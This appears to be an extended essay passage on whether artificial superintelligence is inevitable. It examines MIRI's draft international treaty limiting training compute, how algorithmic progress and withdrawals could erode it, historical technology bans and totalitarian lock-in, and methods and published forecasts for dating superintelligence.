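Whether rivals would sign a treaty depends on how they weigh the danger of superintelligence against what they could gain from it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, has drafted a treaty they might sign. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the complete draft, which has 15 articles. The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council on which each had a veto, and would press every other country to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only those two countries stopped, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

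The treaty would limit the number of floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, used to train a model. Nobody could use more than 10^24 operations to train a new model, or more than 10^23 to train an existing one further. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24, so developers had already exceeded the limit when Scher and colleagues wrote. Training that used between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Training that used fewer than 10^22 would need no approval. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

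Inspectors could enforce these limits because AI chips are expensive and very few factories make them. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual owns that many. A cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, then use cameras, power readings and other checks to confirm that the owners were running existing models rather than training new ones. If the inspectors couldn't confirm this, the owners would have to switch the chips off.

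Limits on computation fail if researchers keep finding ways to build more capable AI with less of it. The treaty would therefore also ban research into more efficient training, better AI chips, and ways of spreading training over many small sites, while allowing work on particular uses such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which they think is few enough for governments to interview and track. The treaty would also grant asylum to whistleblowers.

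A country under suspicion would have 24 hours to admit inspectors. If sanctions and diplomacy failed to stop a project, other countries could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres, and the signatories would promise not to retaliate. The same would apply to countries that had never signed. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment.

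The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, was once much less hopeful about such treaties. Its paper *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) said that AI's benefits and competitive advantages "would make a restrictive global treaty difficult to enforce". Yudkowsky and colleagues also suspected that AI was mainly a software problem, which would have left inspectors with little hardware to monitor. The institute now holds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. Part of this change is easy to justify, because the leading systems turned out to need enormous data centres that are hard to hide. But the benefits and competitive advantages that the 2010 paper named as obstacles have both grown.

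### Where the treaty is weak

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to sign, and that they cannot predict how well enforcement would work. They think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. By their figures, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, worth about $31 million in 2025, could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in a year, about 30 times the limit.

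Surprise inspections would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own sites. In practice, each would have to rely on its spies and satellites to watch the other. This arrangement would still be better than the 1972 treaty on biological weapons, which has no inspectors. Rivals have also accepted closer scrutiny before, when the Americans and Soviets agreed to inspections of each other's nuclear sites in the START treaty of 1991.

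Because the treaty lets most data centres keep running, a country that decided to break it might need little time to build a superintelligence. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them instead, such a country might need a decade or more, and others would have time to intervene. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the data centres running, despite the greater risk, because people would otherwise lose the AI services they already use.

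They also assumed that running existing models would do little to bring superintelligence closer. That was reasonable in August 2025, but AI has since taken on much more of Anthropic's research. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that restrictions on human researchers would achieve much less once machines could do the research. (He works at the institute and is not the Barnett at Mechanize who argues for determinism.) A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but others can then run it on a few. Nobody has found a way to prove to a rival that every copy of a model has been deleted. Small clusters also become more useful every year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that better methods cut the price of running open-weight models of a given ability about 3.2-fold a year, not counting savings from cheaper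 hardware.

Peter Barnett concludes that governments may pass a point of no return without noticing. They could reverse some setbacks, such as a refusal to admit inspectors, but they could hardly recall a dangerous model from everyone who had downloaded it or make researchers forget a better algorithm. A treaty signed in 2030 might therefore last much less time than the same treaty signed in 2026.

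Even a perfectly effective treaty would not refute the inevitability claim. Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until people can build it safely. Their treaty has no expiry date, but the signatories would lift the ban if researchers met its conditions. The ban would become permanent only if nobody ever met those conditions, or if later generations wanted it for its own sake.

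### How better algorithms wear down a limit

Suppose that building a superintelligence with today's methods would take 10^27 operations, 1,000 times the treaty's limit. Nobody knows the true figure, but the example shows how quickly a fixed limit can lose its force. If better methods halve the requirement every year, they cut it by a factor of 1,024 in ten years, and a developer could then build the machine without exceeding the limit. More generally, the limit lasts

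T = ln M / ln r

years, where M is the margin, here 1,000, and r is the factor by which the requirement falls each year.

Most recent estimates of r are higher than two. Scher and colleagues use three. At that rate, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models on a single scale of ability and compared the computation used by models of different ages. Their central estimate was six, though the figures ranged from one, which means no progress, to 50.

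Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold progress a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between two and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the treaty, gives the highest of these estimates. It measures how much less compute later models need to match earlier ones.

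| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Halving time | How long a 1,000-fold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple example | 2 times | 12 months | 10 years |
| Scher and colleagues | 3 times | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 4.6 months | 3.9 years |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 3.6 months | 3 years |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team | 60 times | 2 months | 1.7 years |

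With Epoch AI's best guess, the ten years shrink to three. But all these rates come from a period when researchers had more computing power every year, and a treaty would end that growth. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that an earlier study had found between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular innovations, added estimates from other research, and could explain less than a 100-fold gain at that scale. Most of the rest seems to come from changes that help large models more than small ones. The most important of these was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

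A 100-fold gain in 11 years is about 1.5-fold a year, and at that rate a 1,000-fold margin would last more than 16 years. The treaty's margin would probably run out sooner, because 10^24 operations is far larger than the scale Gundlach and colleagues tested. Epoch AI also points out that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results across five orders of magnitude, and thinks much of the measured progress came from better training data, which a limit on computation would not stop. Still, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a similar pattern from a separate review, in which researchers needed a lot of computing power to develop and test the largest advances. A limit on computation would therefore slow some of the research that would weaken the limit.

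The research ban would make a bigger difference. If it slowed progress to a tenth of its present pace, a margin that would have lasted three years would last thirty. The ban would also have to cover chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that computing performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. Five more years at that rate would cut the price of 16 H100s' worth of computing from $500,000 to about $68,000, which many more potential rule-breakers could afford.

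Officials could also lower the limits as methods improved. The draft lets the treaty's technical director lower them immediately for thirty days while the Executive Council decides whether to keep the change. But if the largest cluster allowed without inspection had to shrink by two-thirds each year, it would go from 16 chips to one in two and a half years, and inspectors would then have to watch ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

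A treaty can also end because a member leaves. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty ended in 1936 because Japan withdrew. The United States left the 1972 treaty on anti-missile defences in 2002 and the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted since 1970, but North Korea left it and built nuclear weapons. If a treaty has a 3 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has an even chance of surviving about 23 years and a 5 per cent chance of surviving a century. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving a century is 37 per cent.

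Given both problems, a treaty that limited computation but left researchers free to work might delay superintelligence by 3 to 10 years. A treaty that also kept most researchers away from the work might hold for 10 to 40 years, if the great powers signed it before machines could replace those researchers. These are guesses, and the second could be too low if people lost interest in starting again after a long halt.

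### One state's ban at home

A government can suppress research in its own country without anyone else's agreement. Several governments have suppressed or abandoned a useful technology for a long time, but these are famous cases, and people tend to forget bans that failed within a few years.

| Case | Dates | What ended it | Did outsiders end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on guns in Tokugawa Japan | 1607 to 1853 | American warships arrived | Yes |
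| Ming ban on private sea trade | 1371 to 1567 | Smugglers defeated it, and the state wanted taxes | Partly, because foreign buyers made smuggling pay |
| End of the great Ming voyages | 1433 to 1644 | The dynasty fell before anyone resumed them | No |
| Soviet ban on genetics | 1948 to 1964 | Khrushchev fell from power | Partly, through the example of foreign science |

The shoguns who ruled Japan restricted guns but never banned them completely. From 1607 they made the main gunsmiths get official permission for their orders, and few customers wanted more guns now that the civil wars were over. Farmers kept many of the old ones to scare animals away from their crops. The restrictions were therefore easy to maintain, and nothing inside Japan seems to have been close to ending them when the Americans came.

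In China, the first Ming emperor banned private sea trade in 1371. His son sent state fleets as far as East Africa, but the last voyage ended in 1433, when officials objected to the cost and the army needed money to face the Mongols. The voyages had brought prestige more than profit, so later emperors had little reason to resume them. Private trade was profitable, and smugglers and pirates eventually made the ban unworkable. In 1567 the government legalised most of the trade and taxed it.

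In August 1948, with Stalin's support, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko declared victory over genetics, and the Soviet authorities closed laboratories and dismissed researchers. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, had already died in prison in 1943. Nikita Khrushchev also protected Lysenko, and the ban collapsed soon after Khrushchev lost power in October 1964. Although no foreign power forced the change, the Soviet physicists who campaigned against Lysenko could point to what biologists abroad had discovered about DNA. Without that example, the ban might have lasted longer.

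A country's ban on a technology can evidently last for centuries if the technology gives its users little advantage, or if the country has no dangerous rivals. But during past bans, other countries kept improving guns, crossing oceans and studying genes. If one state banned AI research for 200 years, this might delay the rest of the world by only the six months that Scher and colleagues estimate for an American pause. The delay would be longer if the state also controlled something others could not yet replace, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips, but even then it would last only until someone else learned to make them.

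### A regime with no outside

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a totalitarian world state could last for a very long time. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union and Maoist China changed because later leaders lost faith in the system, partly because they saw how much richer other countries had become. A world state would have no enemies to defeat it, no better country for its subjects to envy and nowhere for them to flee.

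Caplan thought succession was the main remaining danger to such a regime, because a reformer like Mikhail Gorbachev might inherit power. Suppose each ruler lasts 25 years, so a regime must get through 40 successions to last 1,000 years. If each succession has a 10 per cent chance of producing a reformer, the regime has an even chance of lasting about 165 years and a 1.5 per cent chance of lasting 1,000. If the chance of a reformer is 1 per cent, the regime has a 67 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. Caplan thought new technology could make succession less dangerous, for example by extending a ruler's life or helping the regime select loyal subjects.

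He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. He had no data to calculate this from. The chance of a thousand-year ban on superintelligence by this route must be lower, since not every such government would impose one.

Some repressive governments might strongly want AI, because watching everybody takes a great deal of labour. In 1989 the East German secret police employed about 91,000 people full time to control a population of 16 million. At that ratio, a world state would need some 45 million officers, who would need to be watched too. Machines that could listen to every conversation would be cheaper and less likely to sympathise with the people they were watching. Ideological objections might not stop these governments from building AI. In the early 1950s, Soviet engineers built computers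 for the weapons programme even as Soviet writers denounced cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, as a bourgeois pseudoscience.

But a regime could keep current AI for surveillance and prohibit anything more capable, since current AI can already transcribe and sort conversations on an enormous scale. Its rulers would have no military rival to keep up with, and a machine cleverer than they were could threaten their power. The threat to the ban would come from inside the regime. A faction might build a better system to seize power, or a dying ruler might hope that one could find a cure.

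In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could keep an institution stable for millions of years, because it can copy its goals exactly and never needs a successor. A regime that wanted to ban superintelligence forever might therefore want to build an AI to enforce the ban. If that AI was itself a superintelligence, the inevitability claim would be true, but if a less capable one was good enough, the regime could be a permanent exception that refutes the claim. Without AI enforcement, a worldwide ban that lasts a century or two seems much more plausible than one that lasts thousands of years. Even a small chance of permanence matters, though, because a permanent ban lowers the long-run odds of superintelligence in a way that a temporary one doesn't.

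### Politics in late 2026

No major government has prohibited the development of superintelligence, but many voters would welcome slower progress. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64 per cent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and 8 per cent thought development was too slow. This is a better starting point for a treaty than its drafters might have expected. But people who think a technology is moving too fast do not necessarily want to ban it, and the poll doesn't show how much they would give up to slow it down.

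President Trump has made mixed statements about AI risk and regulation. In September he called fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*). Later that month he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*). A treaty that put inspectors in American data centres would be an especially robust form of regulation.

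In October 2026, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters (*Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, AsiaOne, October 2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public. Officials who learned to track these exports would have some of the skills needed for a treaty to stop superintelligence, but the controls would leave Chinese companies free to build more capable systems at home.

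The nearest thing to a halt covers only cryptography, the mathematics that protects secret messages and online payments. In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on it. The agency made the request some weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". The NSA has since pushed back on the reports and denied that it is slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

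On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they said they had told the government first, were withholding their methods and had restricted access to the findings. They announced new safeguards but no pause. If the reports of the request are accurate, officials can approach the leading American companies quickly and privately, without a new law. But such a request would cover one subject at two companies, and would not stop a laboratory abroad from finding the same weaknesses.

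## Turn the judgement into a probability with a date

A forecast without a date can never turn out to be wrong. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the growth of coal mining, predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. He named a year, so we can say he was wrong. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, treat him as a forerunner of writers such as Vinge, who declared in 1983 that the Singularity was more certain than the means of reaching it. They find that much of the wider argument about AI concerns how far ahead one can sensibly predict. Someone who expects superintelligence within 500 years and someone who expects none before 2100 may not disagree.

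To replace "inevitable" with a number:

1. Choose a date and a definition of superintelligence, and don't change either.
2. Estimate when people would build it if nothing interrupted the work. A few possible dates, each with a probability, are enough.
3. Estimate the chance each year of an interruption long enough to matter.
4. Subtract the cases in which an interruption comes first, unless the work resumes early enough to meet the date.
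5. Repeat the calculation with other numbers that you find believable.

If p(n) is the probability that the work needs n more years and h is the yearly chance of a permanent interruption, the chance of superintelligence within T years is

P(T) = Σ p(n) · (1 − h)^n

where the sum covers every n up to T.

### Six years away or 44 years away

Suppose that a long interruption, such as a nuclear war or a strict worldwide ban, has a 1.5 per cent chance of starting each year. That number is invented, but it's easier to judge as a chance of about 30 per cent by 2050. Someone who thinks 20 per cent is more accurate would use about 0.9 per cent a year.

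If superintelligence is six years away, the chance that an interruption comes first is 1 − 0.985^6, or about 9 per cent. If it is 44 years away, the chance is about 49 per cent. The annual risk is the same in both cases, but the longer wait leaves many more years in which an interruption could happen.

The same claim can therefore be weak in one decade and strong in another. If superintelligence will arrive in 2032 unless something interrupts the work, there were 67 years to go when Good published his monograph in 1965. With a 1.5 per cent chance of interruption each year, there was a 64 per cent chance that an interruption would come first. With six years left, that chance is now about 9 per cent. A person could reasonably have bet against superintelligence in 1965 and bet on it today without changing their mind about physics or human nature.

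The yearly chance of an interruption may not stay constant, however. Governments are more likely to ban superintelligence, or to attack a rival's data centres, when they think it is close. If the chance were 5 per cent a year, the chance of an interruption within six years would be 26 per cent.

Now suppose that each interruption lasts 30 years, after which the work resumes where it stopped. The table counts from the end of 2026.

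| Years of work left | By 2050 | By 2100, if interruptions are permanent | By 2100, if each lasts 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 91% | 91% | almost 100% |
| 20 | 74% | 74% | 96% |
| 44 | 0% | 51% | 86% |

Whether the interruption ends doesn't affect the probability for 2050, because losing 30 years at any point from now on would push superintelligence past that date. It does greatly affect the probability for 2100. If 44 years of work remain, an interruption that ends after 30 years leaves just enough time to finish in 2100. One more year of delay would bring the probability from 86 per cent back down to 51, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

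### Published forecasts

Most forecasts are about AI short of superintelligence, such as AI that can do nearly all office work. In 2026 Sentinel, a group that watches for global catastrophes, asked its forecasters directly about superintelligence, which it defined as an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. It told them to assume no catastrophe and no slowdown by governments or developers. Their combined estimate ran from 2028 to 2050. If the risk of a long interruption is 1.5 per cent a year, the chance that one comes first is about 3 per cent for someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 and 30 per cent for someone who expects it in 2050.

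The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, expects very fast progress. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The group's earlier *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that its supplementary materials implied an allowance for government intervention, while some of the forecasters were explicitly assuming none. Since then, the group's forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so readers have to allow for interruptions themselves.

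Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The combined forecast gave an even chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, provided that science continued without disruption. When the question was about machines being able to do every occupation, the date was 2116, 69 years later, although the two questions describe almost the same achievement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns about such effects of wording and adds that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their field.

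The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the institute's panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a system would have to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform nine in ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. If it happened, the median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and three quarters before 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, also gave 80 per cent, with a median date of 2047.

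Multiplying the experts' answers gives roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. The question did not tell the experts to assume a world without disruptions, so these figures should already allow for wars and bans. Lowering them further for such interruptions would count the interruptions twice.

### If there is a war or a treaty

Forecasts that assume a war are rare. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that AI forecasters leave out a conflict over Taiwan without saying so, and that the few discussions of how such a war would affect AI are more than two years old.

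One of the few numbers comes from a team of forecasters, Samotsvety (2023), who thought artificial general intelligence was roughly 20 per cent more likely if there was no trouble between China and Taiwan. Suppose this means a probability a fifth higher than their overall forecast, and suppose the chance of trouble was 25 per cent. Then the probability in the event of trouble would have to be only 40 per cent of the overall forecast, because 0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 1. If the chance of trouble was below one in six, the numbers would not fit even if trouble reduced the probability to zero. Notes to the same forecasts give only an 80 to 90 per cent chance of ever reaching artificial general intelligence, because of the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe.

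A war could also speed up AI if governments spent heavily on military research. *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, a question on a play-money betting site, gave this an 18 per cent chance in December 2025. So few people had traded on it that the figure is little better than one person's opinion.

A forecast that assumes a treaty would be useful but easy to misread because, as Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a conditional forecast can differ from a causal one. If voters elect a party because the economy is already bad, a bad economy will tend to follow its victories even if the party does no harm. Similarly, governments might sign a treaty only when AI is advancing alarmingly fast.

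Suppose superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2060 without a treaty, and any treaty delays it by exactly ten years. If governments would sign a treaty in 60 per cent of the 2030 cases and 10 per cent of the 2060 cases, the average arrival date is 2044 with a treaty and 2051 without one. The average is earlier with a treaty because governments sign more often when AI is advancing fast, not because treaties speed it up. To find the effect of a treaty, a forecaster has to compare cases in which AI was advancing equally fast before anyone signed.

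### Who has been wrong, and in which direction

In October, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

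For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of 90 billion dollars by the end of 2026, but they had reached 100 billion by July. Todd predicted a score of 32 per cent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, more than most people did, but AI had reached 94 per cent by September. He had expected the faster progress that began in 2024 to slow down again, at least partly.

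The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, which its AI agents had found in 88 hours (*Why would you ruin your career?*, Live Science, September 2026). According to Alexander, as late as that summer top forecasters had put the chance of this happening in 2026 at only 5 per cent.

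Even people who expected rapid AI progress were surprised by its speed. Lifland and colleagues infer from an outside evaluator's report that Anthropic is now progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4 per cent.

Some forecasts have been accurate. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for that year were mostly close. Forecasters expected 40 per cent on FrontierMath and the result was 40.7, but they were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

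Correcting for past errors is hard because forecasters keep changing their minds. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces the views of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's researchers. His median date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, and to the end of 2029 that August. He and his colleagues now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an earlier review of five groups of experts, found that every group had brought its dates forward and that none seemed especially reliable.

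This record supports earlier dates for skills that a benchmark can measure. It gives less support to earlier dates for superintelligence, because models that do extremely well on benchmarks still fall short of Epoch's standards for its own staff.

### An estimate for 2050 and 2100

I estimate a 50 per cent chance that uninterrupted work produces a superintelligence, by Bostrom's definition, by 2032, rising to 75 per cent by 2046 and 90 per cent by 2070. The remaining 10 per cent covers later dates and the possibility of a lasting barrier. These are judgements, and they lean towards the forecasters who expect it early because the others have mostly underestimated the pace of progress.

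With a 1.5 per cent yearly chance of a long interruption, the probability of superintelligence by 2050 is 64 per cent. By 2100 it is 87 per cent if each interruption lasts 30 years and 72 per cent if every interruption is permanent. The actual probability for 2100 is probably between those two, since interruptions would vary in length.

*Forecasting AI 2025 update* (Carlini, 2025) gives a good reason to try other numbers. Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90 per cent sure contained the right answer, for example for the share of contestants that the best AI would beat in a programming contest. They could have answered "between 0 and 100 per cent", but most gave ranges so narrow that no result could fall within more than half of them.

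The next table shows how the probability for 2050 changes with the two main inputs.

| If nothing interrupts the work | 0.5% risk a year | 1.5% risk a year | 5% risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% by 2032, another 25% by 2046 | 37% | 32% | 20% |
| 50% by 2032, another 25% by 2046 | 71% | 64% | 46% |
| 80% by 2032, another 10% by 2046 | 87% | 80% | 62% |

The probability here depends more on the difficulty of building a superintelligence than on the risk of interruption. Making the risk ten times as large lowers the middle estimate by 25 percentage points, while moving from the top row to the bottom row, at a risk of 1.5 per cent, raises the probability by 48 points. The risk of interruption would matter much more for someone who puts most of the probability after 2060.

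### Errors that spoil the estimate

People often count a delay as prevention. Suppose a treaty stops work on superintelligence in 2028, four years before it would have succeeded, and collapses 30 years later. Superintelligence then arrives in about 2062. The treaty kept it from arriving by 2050, but not by 2100. Reporting the 2050 result as "the treaty stopped it" wrongly implies that superintelligence never arrives.

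Multiplying risks that share a cause as though they were independent is also a mistake. Suppose five kinds of interruption each have a 10 per cent chance of happening by 2050. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.9 to the power five, or 59 per cent. But a war between the United States and China could destroy chip factories, cause a depression and lead governments to take over private laboratories. If all five could happen only together, as parts of the same war, the chance of avoiding them all would be 90 per cent.

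The same problem affects estimates of arrival. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplies the chances of a series of necessary events. A reader objected that two of them, cheap AI labour and a huge increase in chip production, were likely to happen together. The reply was that each figure already assumed the earlier steps had succeeded, and that the 46 per cent for chip production would otherwise have been far lower. Multiplying the chances this way is correct, but small errors in each step can still greatly change the result of a long chain. Ten steps with an 80 per cent chance each give 11 per cent overall, while ten with a 90 per cent chance give 35 per cent.

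Another error is to judge the risk from a society that happened to survive. People have lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years without a nuclear war that stopped technological progress. The chance of this would have been 30 per cent if the risk were 1.5 per cent a year, and 89 per cent if it were 0.15 per cent, so survival favours the lower figure by only about three to one. It may be even weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, since nobody would be left to record the bad outcome. Survivors could record a smaller war, so the absence of such a war is better evidence.

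Finally, people shift the definition of superintelligence, often without noticing. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about when the first "weakly general" AI will arrive, which must pass several tests, including learning an old video game. In June 2026, the median forecast from about 1,700 people was June 2028. A harder question on the site, which Barnett (2020) set out in *Date of Artificial General Intelligence*, also requires the system to assemble a model car. In October 2025, the estimates were August 2027 for the weaker system and October 2033 for the harder one. Neither system would have to be a superintelligence. Someone who takes the date from the easier question and the consequences from Bostrom's definition will expect those consequences years too soon. A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by raising the standard each time a machine meets it, so that superintelligence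 always seems equally far away.

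## What follows for action if the claim is true

Even if superintelligence were certain to arrive by 2100, that forecast alone would not give anyone a reason to act. Everyone expects to die eventually, but few people treat that as a reason to die sooner. Many people would still conclude that they might as well help to build superintelligence, since somebody will. To support that conclusion, they would also need to know what their own work would change and whether the change would be good.

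### Hasten it or wait for others

Barnett and colleagues, the determinists at Mechanize, make this inference openly. They think AI agents that replace workers will eventually outcompete AI tools that help them, so "the only real choice" is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it. They recommend hastening it because they expect great wealth, cures that could add many years to billions of lives, and perhaps control over pain and mood. They end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

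Mechanize sells AI developers virtual environments for training their systems. Google proposed a deal for the company's technology and staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). The three writers therefore gain if engineers believe them. That is a good reason to check their argument, but not to accept or reject it.

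The argument that "someone else will build it" can be used to claim that joining the work does no harm, because the result would be the same without you. It can also be used to claim that joining does good, because the result comes sooner. Both claims can't be true of the same engineer. If the work changes nothing, Mechanize can offer recruits a salary but can't tell them they will help save lives. If it brings automation closer, they share the responsibility for whatever arrives early. Barnett and colleagues rely mainly on the second claim, which is consistent with their determinism but concedes that people can still choose the speed.

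### Would somebody else do the same work?

Mechanize has competitors. Bespoke Labs, which also builds training environments for AI agents, has raised $40 million from investors who include insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Plato has raised $16 million to build simulated jobs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). If Mechanize closed tomorrow, its customers could probably get much of what they need elsewhere.

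Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, argues in *Technocalvinism* that individuals matter more than this suggests, because very few people can push AI forward. His title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and, when the researcher refused, reportedly added another half a billion. A company that could easily find someone equally good would not do this. But a few months' lead over a rival may be worth that much to Meta and still hardly change when the world gets the technology.

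If a team stops working on superintelligence, others will probably do some but not all of its work in most cases. Suppose a team's work would bring superintelligence ten days closer, but others would do nine-tenths of that work if the team disbanded. The team then brings superintelligence only one day closer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most of them. If so, arriving one day earlier could save a great many lives. But it would also leave one day less to prepare. If each extra year of preparation lowered the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, losing a day would cause about 220,000 deaths in expectation, in a world of eight billion people.

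In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover described the flaw in the excuse that one person's contribution makes no difference. He imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are about to eat bowls of beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so every bandit can use the excuse, yet the whole village goes hungry. Hundreds of engineers who each consider themselves replaceable are in the same position as the bandits.

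Some people instead say they should join because whoever took their place would be less careful. O'Sullivan observes that AI companies justify their haste this way, each pointing to a competitor that might build the machine without proper safeguards. This could be a good reason for the most careful company, but not for all of them, because they can't all be more careful than the rest.

### Does the date matter?

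If superintelligence is certain to come, the date is one of the main things people can still affect. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people alive today and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If a successful superintelligence cut everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it at once would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33 per cent.

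That calculation compares launching now with never launching, and "never" isn't an option if the inevitability claim is true. Bostrom's second model is more relevant, because it asks how long to wait while researchers make the machine safer. If the risk starts at p and falls at a continuous rate r, the best waiting time is

t = (1/r) · ln( p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) )

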